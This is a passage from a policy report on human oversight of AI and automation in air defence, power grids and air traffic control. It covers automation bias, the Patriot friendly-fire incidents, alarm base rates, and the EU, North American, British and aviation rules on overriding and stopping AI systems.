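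After this, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The precaution contributed to the next shootdown. According to Hawley, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor used its own seeker to find a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

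These were two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

Investigators and later researchers disagree about what mattered most. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors for the Tornado, including the rules of engagement and aircraft routes. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) blames a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software, and argues that a better organisational culture would not have prevented the malfunction. Hawley puts more weight on naive trust and poor training.

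The Tornado case fits several of these explanations. A more sceptical crew might have waited, but they had little information to test the computer's answer against. Giving them a bigger role without better communications would still have left them guessing.

Teaching crews to distrust computers would create a different danger. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

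### Why operators learn to ignore alarms

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Alarms are an imperfect solution because, when real faults are rare, most warnings from even an accurate alarm are false.

Suppose an AI checks a grid once a minute, and one check in 10,000 coincides with a real fault. The AI detects 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal checks. Then:

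share of alarms that are real = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 1%

In a typical week, a detector gives operators about 100 false alarms and one real one. If they dismiss every alarm, they will be right 99% of the time but miss every fault. Checking every alarm, at five minutes each, takes about 72 minutes a day, so 20 such detectors would require someone to check alarms 24 hours a day.

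A second detector, equally accurate and completely independent, could help. If an alarm sounds only when both signal a fault, about half of all alarms are real, and the pair still catches 98% of faults.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Operators can record their own decision before they see the AI's, so that its advice doesn't influence their first judgement. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two similar measures in 2021 with 199 people online. The measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective ones least. Horowitz and Kahn also had everyone answer first, so their experiment cannot show whether this helped. The method takes time, which a traffic manager comparing reroutes probably has but a controller with two minutes to separate two jets may not.

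Software can instead offer several options, as GridOptions does, but Leyli-abadi and colleagues give no measurements of how this affects operators' trust. A list of options can also restrict the person choosing. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which AI determines which options a commander sees. An officer choosing among five buildings to strike may never learn that waiting an hour was possible. Operators should therefore be able to add their own option and have the software assess it.

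Software can also show how uncertain it is. At West Point, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the aid was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Members of the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. But the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random, so the descriptions were unrelated to its accuracy. In real life, the cadets' response would be sensible if such labels were true, but dangerous if a supplier overstated its testing.

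Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) also found, in an online fact-checking experiment, that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy in their analysis was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. That may suit fact-checking, but in a control room it would recreate Bainbridge's problem, because staff would get only the hard cases and lose the routine ones that keep them in practice.

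Bainbridge suggested preserving skills through a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. Nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge also recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems. Hawley similarly wants crews to practise on difficult cases until they know when to doubt the system. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to its training and taught crews to question Patriot's classifications. But by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened the training, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

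The number of staff determines how much checking is possible. Shereshevsky contrasts a traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI that produces 50 a day. If it takes 30 minutes to check a target properly, 50 targets take 25 hours, slightly more than three officers can cover in eight-hour shifts. A single officer would have less than ten minutes for each. But adding people does not always add independent checks. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes research in which flight crews given wrong automated cues followed them more often than crews with paper checklists did, and talked less before deciding.

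Finally, people need protection when they refuse to follow the AI. Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for overseers of high-risk systems to be able to disregard or override the output, but a manager who treats every override as a mistake can make that ability useless. Crews got a confusing message from the Patriot cases. Investigators cleared the crew that had trusted the system and shot down the Tornado. In the F-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in charge for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley considered this unfair hindsight. Some reasonable refusals will inevitably turn out to be wrong, so a useful policy would protect those too. None of the experiments above tested such protection, since their participants had no careers at stake.

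### AI4REALNET's framework

AI4REALNET, a European Union research project, tries to build several of these remedies into the design of AI for grids, railways and air traffic. Participants include the grid operators RTE and TenneT, the German and Swiss railways and the Portuguese air traffic service NAV Portugal. Mussi and colleagues describe decisions as a loop in which either the human or the AI explores possible actions and the other checks them. For example, a grid operator might propose a switching plan for the AI to test, or the reverse.

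The AI is also supposed to help operators learn. It can explain its advice, let them explore alternatives, prompt them to think a problem through, or "mirror" their habits. For example, it might show an air traffic supervisor that they usually split a busy sector later than their colleagues do. This answers Bainbridge better than a screen on which operators can only accept or reject advice, because it gives them part of the work. Mussi and colleagues observe that existing decision-support systems often increase monotonous monitoring.

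The framework from Leyli-abadi and colleagues includes a regulatory officer who assesses whether the final decision complies with standards. That could work for next week's maintenance plan, but there would be no time for it when a power line is about to trip. In air traffic control, the possible arrangements include full automation, where people revise a plan only after the AI has carried it out. Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that how far human oversight is feasible is still an open question. Both papers set out designs and requirements, so they are not evidence that operators make better decisions using those designs.

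### What people can do in the time they have

Bainbridge held that failures unfolding within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build a plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. With a little more time, people can use responses they have practised until they no longer have to think about them, but they need several minutes to work out what is happening. Applying this to the systems in this report gives roughly the following limits.

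| Time available | Example | Approving each action | Overriding or withdrawing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few seconds | Frequency falling after a power station trips | Impossible | Only through an automatic switch to a backup |
| About 30 seconds to 2 minutes | Incoming missile; two aircraft converging | Yes or no, with little time to investigate | Possible for staff who are already watching and have practised |
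| Several minutes to an hour | Overloaded line; reroute around a storm | Possible, with time for some independent checks | Possible if the fallback is ready |
| Hours or days | Tomorrow's switching plan; a list of proposed targets | Possible, with time to develop alternatives, if there are enough staff | Possible |

People can set limits for all of these cases, but only in advance. Someone can also be held responsible for the result in every case, though it should not always be the operator. When the operator has only seconds to act, most of the responsibility belongs to those who chose the automatic mode, wrote the criteria for recognising a threat and decided how much to train the crew.

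## What does the law require of AI in power grids?

From 2 December 2027, European Union law will require that people be able to understand, override and stop some of the AI used in power grids. These requirements mostly do not apply to forecasting, the main use of AI in grids. North America has no binding reliability standard written for AI, but its existing standards require certified people in control rooms and restrict which software can reach important equipment.

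| Rule | Force in December 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law, but not yet applicable | Human oversight, logs, risk management |
| EU AI Act, AI literacy | Binding | Measures to help staff understand AI |
| NERC reliability standards | Binding in the US and much of Canada | Certified operators, control of access and changes |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Binding | A risk policy for AI that controls critical infrastructure |
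| New York's order of September 2026 | Binding | An inventory of AI uses |
| Arizona's inquiry | Gathering information | Nothing about how utilities run AI |
| Ofgem's AI guidance | Advice | Good practice, alongside binding licence conditions |
| Joint guidance from nine security agencies | Advice | Nothing |

### Which grid systems the EU AI Act covers

The main duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems, including AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, counts a component as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for purposes such as efficiency or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

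The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply the idea to particular products. They date from May, before the amended definition became law, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version. Even a final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

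| AI system | High-risk in the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drone controls guarding a site | Yes | Directly protects the infrastructure |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | Monitors critical functions |
| Anomaly detection used to improve future operation | No | Only informs people's decisions |
| Warnings to the control room of a coming outage | No | One precaution among several, and takes no action itself |
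| Demand forecasts | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Forecasts of imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | No direct link to harm |
| Detection of intruders on the grid's communication network | No | Serves only cyber security |

The draft's examples leave it unclear whether monitoring tools are high-risk. Software that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability is high-risk, but software that detects anomalies and warns the control room of an outage is not. The Commission explains the second classification by saying that a mistaken warning does not create an outage, but this overlooks missed warnings, which were the problem in Ohio in 2003. A supplier of an AI alarm system could cite an example in the draft to support either classification. The amended definition favours treating the system as high-risk if a missed alarm would endanger people.

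The exclusion of imbalance forecasts is also debatable. The Commission accepts that a bad forecast could affect grid stability and lead to a malfunction in supply, but finds no direct link to harm. By this reasoning, GridOptions is probably not high-risk, because it only recommends actions. A learned controller that held the voltage on a main line probably would be, even if its maker sold it as a way to reduce losses, because its failure could damage equipment or cut power to a hospital.

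The European Commission decides whether a system is high-risk by looking at what it is for, and treats human oversight as a duty that follows from that classification. Adding a person who approves the output therefore does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk group. Systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks can be exempt, but a supplier cannot obtain the exemption by dividing an AI agent into modules that each look harmless. If the modules together serve a high-risk purpose, the whole system is high-risk.

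The draft tells companies to consider whether another system could prevent the harm if the AI failed. This is a reasonable way to measure danger, but it could exempt a voltage controller from the Act's oversight duties because a conventional controller is available as a backup. If that backup later deteriorated from lack of use, the classification would be based on protection that no longer existed.

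The draft also limits the electricity rules to companies that a member state has identified as critical under a 2022 directive on the resilience of essential services. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at a national grid operator but unregulated at a small local one. The high-risk category excludes safety components in nuclear energy production but may include AI in a nuclear plant's electrical parts. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a reading of the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the result a "narrow gateway".

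### What Article 14 lets people do

The Act's rule on human oversight is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text. A supplier must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
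- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it through a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

All five apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a company can argue about how much each requires.

Article 14 clearly covers two of the four powers described at the start of this report, override and withdrawal. It does not require anyone to approve each action. The Act does require at least two people to confirm a match, in most cases, when an AI system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. It has no similar rule for AI in power grids, even if the system could disconnect a city.

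The words "in a safe state" matter more for a grid than for most products, because stopping an AI that runs equipment can endanger the grid. The sensible reading is that the stop procedure must pass control to something that can keep the grid stable. Article 14 does not set a time limit for this handover or require anyone to test it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use high-risk AI, including grid companies, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The requirements for authority and support could help an operator whose manager objects to overrides, but the article does not expressly protect anyone from punishment for refusing the AI's advice.

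*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises how the Act divides this work. Suppliers have to make overseers aware of automation bias, but the bias is partly caused by conditions the grid company controls, such as staffing and time pressure. The paper also questions how an authority could enforce a duty to enable awareness. An inspector can confirm that a manual contains a warning about over-reliance, but would need records of how operators handled wrong advice to know whether the warning worked.

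The other high-risk duties include managing risks, checking training data, keeping automatic logs and achieving suitable accuracy and cyber security. The supplier of an AI system for electricity supply normally assesses its own compliance, without an outside certifier. It registers the system with national authorities rather than in the EU's public database. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the higher limit applies to large companies.

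National authorities also enforce the law. The 2026 amendments made the EU's AI Office solely responsible for many systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, but excluded those used in critical infrastructure. If an AI company sold a grid agent built on its own language model, each country's authority would have to supervise it and would need the expertise to do so.

Suppliers must report serious incidents, but one definition of a serious incident is poorly suited to blackouts. It requires "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Operators restored supply within a day of the Iberian collapse, so a supplier could argue that a similar outage was reversible. Deaths, serious injuries and serious damage to property count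 separately, so many large blackouts would qualify on those grounds.

### When the European duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply to electricity from 2 August 2026. The amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for electricity and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. The European Union attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

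A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk AI, the one on quality management, had appeared, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The new dates apply whether or not the rest are ready, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on another extension.

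Systems already in service may be exempt for much longer. If a grid company starts using an AI controller in November 2027, the high-risk duties apply only if the controller's design changes significantly after 2 December, so it could run for ten years without them. The test applies to the type and model of a system, so later copies of the same product may also be exempt. Whether retraining counts as a significant design change could become an important dispute, because a retrained model may behave differently even if its design stays the same.

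Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. States own all or part of several European grid operators, but these companies may not count as public authorities.

Grid companies already have one AI duty, which is to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the amended text does not require them to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A separate 2017 EU regulation on operating transmission systems requires grid operators to train and certify the staff who run the grid in real time, whether or not the AI they use is high-risk.

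The Act treats aviation and defence differently from power grids. It leaves AI in civil aviation products largely to aviation law, but requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The exclusion for military, defence and national security covers only AI used exclusively for those purposes, so a grid controller is not exempt just because one of the lines it manages supplies an air base.

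### How North American standards constrain AI indirectly

The reliability rules that FirstEnergy broke in 2003 were voluntary. Congress made such rules enforceable in 2005. NERC now writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them and can impose penalties of more than $1.5 million per violation per day. NERC's white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations* (2024) discusses AI tools for control rooms but creates no obligations.

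PER-003, the NERC standard on staff credentials, requires transmission companies to fill real-time operating positions with system operators who hold a valid NERC certificate. NERC's glossary defines a system operator as "an individual", so an AI agent cannot hold one of these positions. The standard does not limit how much of the work software may do, though. A certified operator could sit beside an agent that watches the grid, switches lines and makes nearly every decision.

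The next difficulty is giving orders to other companies. Under TOP-001, the transmission company must keep its area reliable through its own actions or by issuing "operating instructions". Power stations and local distributors must obey these unless doing so is physically impossible or would break safety, equipment or legal requirements. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel, so a power station that received an order from the agent alone would have good grounds to ask for a person to confirm it.

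NERC's retired standard PER-001 required companies to give their operators the responsibility and authority to act in real time. TOP-001 puts the duty to act on the company, but it still requires companies to let operators approve planned outages and maintenance of their monitoring and control equipment. If the agent is part of that equipment, its vendor should not be able to take it down for an update during a storm without the operator's agreement.

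Another standard, TOP-010, addresses the failure in Ohio. Companies must have a monitor that alerts operators when the alarm processor has failed. They must also have a process for judging the quality of the analysis behind their real-time assessments, showing operators the result and correcting problems. This second requirement would cover an AI model that does the analysis, but the standard does not set an error rate that the model must meet.

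### Access, retraining and automatic switching

NERC's cyber security standards, known as CIP, apply most directly to equipment whose loss or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. An AI agent's computer would meet that test if it could open breakers on important lines. A model that forecasts the next day's demand usually would not, even though a bad forecast could leave the grid short of reserve.

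For equipment that passes the test, CIP-005 requires a network boundary that blocks all traffic the company has not specifically allowed and justified. A person who connects remotely to the more important systems must go through an intermediate computer and prove their identity in at least two ways. NERC defines this "interactive remote access" as access by a person and excludes communication between systems. An AI agent that logs in from outside may therefore count legally as a system-to-system connection, even though it behaves like a remote engineer. If the connection belongs to a vendor, the company must still be able to find it and cut it off.

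CIP-004 has a similar gap. It requires background checks and training for people with access to important systems. A company can't run a background check on a language-model agent, so it would have to decide which person is answerable for the agent's access.

Change-control rules also fit AI awkwardly. Under CIP-010, a company records a baseline for each important system, including its operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches. It must authorise changes to the baseline and check their effect on security. For the most important control centres, it must also test changes beforehand where technically feasible, and look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days. Retraining might alter a model's behaviour without changing anything in the baseline. A cautious company would record the model's version in the baseline, but the standard was written for software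 whose behaviour changes only when someone installs something. Mondaq (2026), a legal overview for power generators, also warns that frequent model updates could make the CIP requirements hard to meet.

None of these rules forbids closed-loop control. Utilities already use "remedial action schemes", which detect predetermined conditions and automatically disconnect generators, cut demand or rearrange the grid. Standard PRC-012 requires the regional reliability coordinator to review a new or functionally modified scheme before it enters service, and normally allows four months for this. Planners must re-evaluate each scheme at least once every five years.

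This is the closest thing in the NERC standards to a licence for an autonomous controller, and a learned agent that switched lines might need it. But the agent's owner would struggle to list the "predetermined" conditions under which it acts, and if each new version counted as a functional change, a four-month review would make monthly retraining impractical. A smaller controller might avoid the review, because the definition excludes devices that regulate voltage at one substation using only measurements from that substation, however their software makes decisions.

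### Who answers when the AI breaks a standard

The duties belong to the companies registered with NERC. If a company exceeds a limit because its operator believed an AI tool that wrongly reported a line as safe, NERC's case is against the company. NERC has no case against the AI's vendor unless the vendor is also registered for that work.

Mondaq treats it as an open question whether a decision by AI carries the same legal exposure as a decision by a person. The wording of the standards suggests that it does, since they require results from the company and make no exception for the tools it uses. NERC does not apply strict liability in the traditional sense, but companies risk substantial penalties even for unintentional violations. Its penalty guidelines consider the company's record, whether it reported itself, how it cooperated, and whether managers were involved in an intentional violation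 or tried to conceal one. Logs of what the AI advised and what the operator knew would therefore help a company defend itself.

People who suffer losses in a blackout would have to use ordinary liability law. They might sue the vendor over a defective product or the generating company for poor testing and supervision. They might even argue that letting AI control a safety-critical system is abnormally dangerous, which would make the generating company liable without proof of negligence. American utilities' terms of service often limit claims for ordinary negligence in an outage, and standard insurance may exclude losses from AI or cyber incidents. Some customers could therefore prove who was at fault and still recover little.

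The EU's new product liability directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products sold after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was negligent. Courts can presume some of these points when the technical evidence is too complex.

### Montana's missing off-switch

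Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly protects private owners and users of computers from the state. A government restriction on lawful computing must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The Act also has a short rule for critical infrastructure that AI controls wholly or partly.

The bill's first version would have required the organisation using the AI to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. It would also have required the organisation to consider the disruption a shutdown might cause and, every year, to review and test a plan for running the facility without AI. These requirements are close to the fallback measures that engineers recommend.

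Legislators removed the shutdown requirement before they passed the bill. The enacted law requires organisations to write a reasonable risk management policy, taking into account a recognised framework such as that of NIST, the US standards institute. An organisation can write this policy after it deploys the system, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. Some summaries still wrongly say that the law requires an off-switch. A policy might include a tested shutdown, but an organisation could comply without one if its policy was otherwise reasonable.

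The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state lawmakers, has promoted the idea elsewhere. Lawmakers in New Hampshire and Ohio introduced right-to-compute proposals in 2025. For grids, the important detail in any such bill is whether it restores the duty to return to human control.

### What New York and Arizona are asking utilities

Two state regulators have started by finding out what AI their utilities use. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI by 16 November. They must also disclose their AI policies and procedures. The commission will compare those policies and procedures with commonly accepted governance frameworks, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

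The order covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set. This definition is much broader than Europe's high-risk group and includes the forecasts that the European draft leaves out. The commission's concerns included invented answers, configuration errors, cyber attacks and "functional brittleness". Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections and finding possible equipment faults.

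Utilities have to answer, but the order does not restrict what they may do with AI. The regulator could see how much authority people have kept if each entry recorded whether the software can send commands, who can stop it and when staff last worked without it, but would learn very little from an entry that reads "AI for grid operations".

The Arizona Corporation Commission opened its inquiry earlier, asking electricity, gas and water utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning. Those uses are mostly advisory, so the answers may reveal little about control of equipment. The commission expected to hold a workshop in October 2026. When Mondaq reviewed the field in August, no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations.

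### Britain relies on guidance and existing licences

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, has chosen guidance over a new law on AI. Its *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2025) sets out good practice on governance, risk and staff competence. Ofgem asks companies to match their controls to the risk of each use and does not list high-risk systems, so the guidance can cover a forecasting model if a mistake would matter. European companies can leave the same model outside the AI Act's main duties.

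The guidance is not enforceable, but Ofgem can act when a company breaks its licence or another binding rule, with fines of up to 10% of turnover. The company is responsible for the result whatever tool it used, which avoids arguments about whether a piece of software is a safety component. However, this approach needs precise rules about results, and an AI controller in Britain would be subject to the same frequency rules that Bell found unclear.

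## What may an AI decide under aviation rules?

Under aviation rules, an AI may advise the people who manage air traffic, but licensed controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. European rules that would let AI make some decisions under supervision are still proposals. The United States has a roadmap for AI in aviation but no binding rules specific to it. The collision-avoidance system in an airliner's cockpit is the only machine whose instructions take precedence over a controller's, and regulators made this clear only after a collision in 2002 killed 71 people.

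### Who has to keep aircraft apart

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for national aviation law, makes one air traffic control unit responsible for each controlled flight at any given time. The unit's controllers need licences, which software cannot hold because ICAO's licensing standards include a minimum age of 21 and a medical examination. Responsibility for keeping two aircraft apart can pass to a pilot, for example one who can see the other aircraft and agrees to stay clear of it.

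In the United States, the FAA's order on air traffic control, JO 7110.65, requires controllers to give first priority to separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts. They must also carry out traffic managers' measures in their own airspace, but never at the expense of separation. This partly answers the question lawmakers asked about SMART, the FAA's route-planning tool. A controller may refuse an accepted reroute that would bring two aircraft too close together, but has no clear right to refuse one just because they think it wastes fuel.

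Bad advice to traffic managers can still make controllers' work harder. Suppose a sector's controllers can handle 15 aircraft at once, and a mistaken forecast leads traffic managers to send 20. The controllers are responsible for keeping all 20 apart, although they had no part in the plan.

These American duties come largely from an order that the FAA can rewrite itself. Congress does not appear to have passed any law that reserves the job of separating aircraft for human controllers.

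### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much authority it takes over from the person using it. It set out most of the scheme in a March 2024 concept paper, which is guidance and not law. A paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific regulators in September adds a Level 0 for software that works in the background.

| Level | What the AI does | Air traffic example | What the person does |
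|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information that no user sees directly | Filtering radar data for other programs | Nothing in real time |
| 1A | Improves the information people see | Predicting how fast aircraft will climb | Makes every decision |
| 1B | Helps people choose | Suggesting the gap between landing aircraft | Chooses and acts |
| 2A | Acts under a person's direction | Sending an instruction that the controller has picked | Can check every decision and stop every action |
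| 2B | Makes some decisions itself and shares the work | Resolving routine conflicts while the controller handles the rest | Watches, and can stop every action |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Running a quiet sector at night | Responds to alerts and overrides when safety requires it |
| 3B | Does the same with nobody involved | Keeping delivery drones apart | Nothing in real time |

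Only the examples for Levels 1A and 1B are EASA's own; the rest are illustrations. In 2024 the agency knew of no compelling Level 2 system outside research, so it invented a virtual co-pilot to explain the idea.

The 1B example concerns the wake of a landing aircraft. Controllers traditionally keep the next aircraft a set distance back, but in a strong headwind it takes longer to cover that distance, so fewer aircraft land each hour. Software can use a time gap instead. Ninety seconds is 3.5 nautical miles at a ground speed of 140 knots and 2.5 at 100 knots. The software calculates the gap, and the controller decides what to tell the pilots.

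Under this scheme, SMART would be Level 1B because it only makes recommendations. A Project Bluebird agent that gave its own instructions to real aircraft would be at least Level 2B.

The levels measure authority but not how many flights a system affects. EASA's example of a Level 1A system would improve the flight-path predictions used across the European network, which involve roughly 300 million calculations a day for 30,000 flights. An error in that system could affect far more aircraft than an error in a Level 2 tool used in one control room. Level 1B also includes software that shows the controller only some of the possible options. EASA still counts the controller's authority as full, despite the risk of the "triage trap" described earlier.

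EASA's guidance is inconsistent about borderline systems. EASA tells applicants to classify a system at the highest level that any part of it reaches. But in a worked example developed with Boeing, it classified an automatic taxiing system as Level 2A even though the system reads a clearance back to the ground controller without the pilot's approval, which is a Level 2B feature. EASA chose the lower level because the system matched it in every other way. Unless the final rules settle this, suppliers will have a reason to argue for the lower level.

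At Level 2, the user stays accountable for the operation. EASA accepted that accountability would need rethinking at Level 3, because the AI would have full authority and the user might be far away or absent.

EASA also limits how critical the AI's job may be. Air traffic software has four assurance levels, and EASA will at first refuse components built with machine learning at the two most demanding levels. Even a tool that only gives advice could therefore be unacceptable if an error in it would be dangerous enough.

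Under the guidance, suppliers should also involve controllers or other users from planning through to approval, and keep a record of this. The American controllers' union says it was not involved in SMART in this way. Suppliers should assess whether users will lose skills, and provide training to prevent it. EASA told the regulators in September that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

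### How learning assurance works

Aviation engineers normally trace software back to written requirements. Nobody wrote the rules inside a learned model, so EASA instead wants evidence about the data, the training and the finished model, an approach it calls learning assurance.

Developers of a model that predicts how fast aircraft will climb, for example, first define the conditions it must handle, such as aircraft types, altitudes and temperatures. They then record where each piece of data came from, check its accuracy and labels, and look for gaps. One method divides the conditions into boxes and counts the records in each. Twenty aircraft types, 10 bands of altitude and 8 of temperature make 1,600 boxes. If the box for heavy freighters at 30,000 feet on a hot day is almost empty, the model's predictions for those conditions will be unreliable. EASA accepts that experts usually have to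 judge case by case whether data is complete.

The developers divide the data into three sets. They fit the model to the training set, compare versions of it on the validation set, and keep the test set aside for the final check. For safety-related uses, the test set must not share any data points with the other two. That rule may be too weak, because two radar readings taken seconds apart in the same climb count as separate data points but are almost identical. Keeping each flight within a single set would solve this.

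For the training itself, developers document the model's design, the learning method and the settings, and show that repeating the process gives consistent results. They also have to put a limit on how much worse the model might perform in service than it did on its training data. EASA gives this formula as one possibility:

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here N is the number of training examples, d measures how complex the type of model is, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With a million examples, a modest d of 1,000 and a δ of 5%, the gap could be as large as 8.7 percentage points. Lowering that limit to one point would take about 124 million examples. Large neural networks have a much higher d, and EASA concedes that the formula often gives useless limits for them without an unreasonable amount of data.

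EASA therefore also accepts limits calculated from the test set, which do not depend on the model's complexity. A standard formula for error rates is √[ln(1/δ) / 2N], where N is now the number of test examples. A million independent examples give a limit of 0.12 percentage points. This is much better, but it still allows about one extra error in every 800 cases. The limit holds only if the test data resembles the data the model will receive in service.

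Developers then check the finished model on the test set. They also test it under extreme conditions, with small disturbances such as sensor noise, and on inputs outside its intended range. If they change the model after a poor result, they may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design. They check the model again after converting it to run on the operational computer, since the conversion can change its output.

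The approved model stays frozen during live operations. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that developers may retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change, while operators watch for declining performance. This gives regulators a fixed model to assess, but its performance can decline between updates.

### From guidance to European rules

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk infrastructure includes road traffic but not air traffic, so the Act's requirements must reach air traffic control through aviation rules. EASA made its first proposal for such rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA says the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and is meant to support AI in the aviation fields the Act names. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) says the proposal is meant to prepare for AI-based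 assistance (Level 1) and human-AI teaming (Level 2).

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers. It warned against rules that could appear to grant AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. On that view, Level 2B would give AI too much authority, even with a controller watching.

The consultation closed in March 2026. By September, EASA had not published its responses to the comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The agency had also promised a second proposal in 2026 to connect the general specifications to existing aviation law. EASA's terms of reference list the regulations it may amend, including those on controllers' licences and air traffic services. At the end of May, EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* showed no second AI proposal, and the agency's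 September paper did not mention one. Without that proposal, the specifications have no firm connection to the rules an air traffic service must follow.

EASA's exploratory work has moved faster. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, and took comments until 12 August. An unofficial summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two ways of overseeing Level 3 systems. A remote person could step in when alerted, or a separate "operational oversight system" could imitate a watchful human. An independent monitor may well be safer than a bored supervisor, but it stretches the meaning of human oversight a long way, because people keep authority only over the limits they set beforehand.

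Industry has no finished standard for showing that a learned component meets such rules. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, formed a joint committee in 2019. It had published two preparatory documents by August 2025, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). A draft of the main standard, also numbered ARP6983 / ED-324, went out for consultation that month. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December. A companion document on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

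### The FAA's roadmap and its own software

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. It covers making AI safe and using AI to improve safety. It sets out principles and plans but no requirements. The FAA wants to work within existing aviation processes, begin with lower-risk uses and rely on industry standards where it can. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing and would need a different kind of assurance. The FAA also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility belongs to the people who design and use it.

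This is close to EASA's approach. The FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon all belonged to the group that helped EASA develop its 2025 proposal, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. The FAA does not appear to have issued binding rules for AI since the roadmap.

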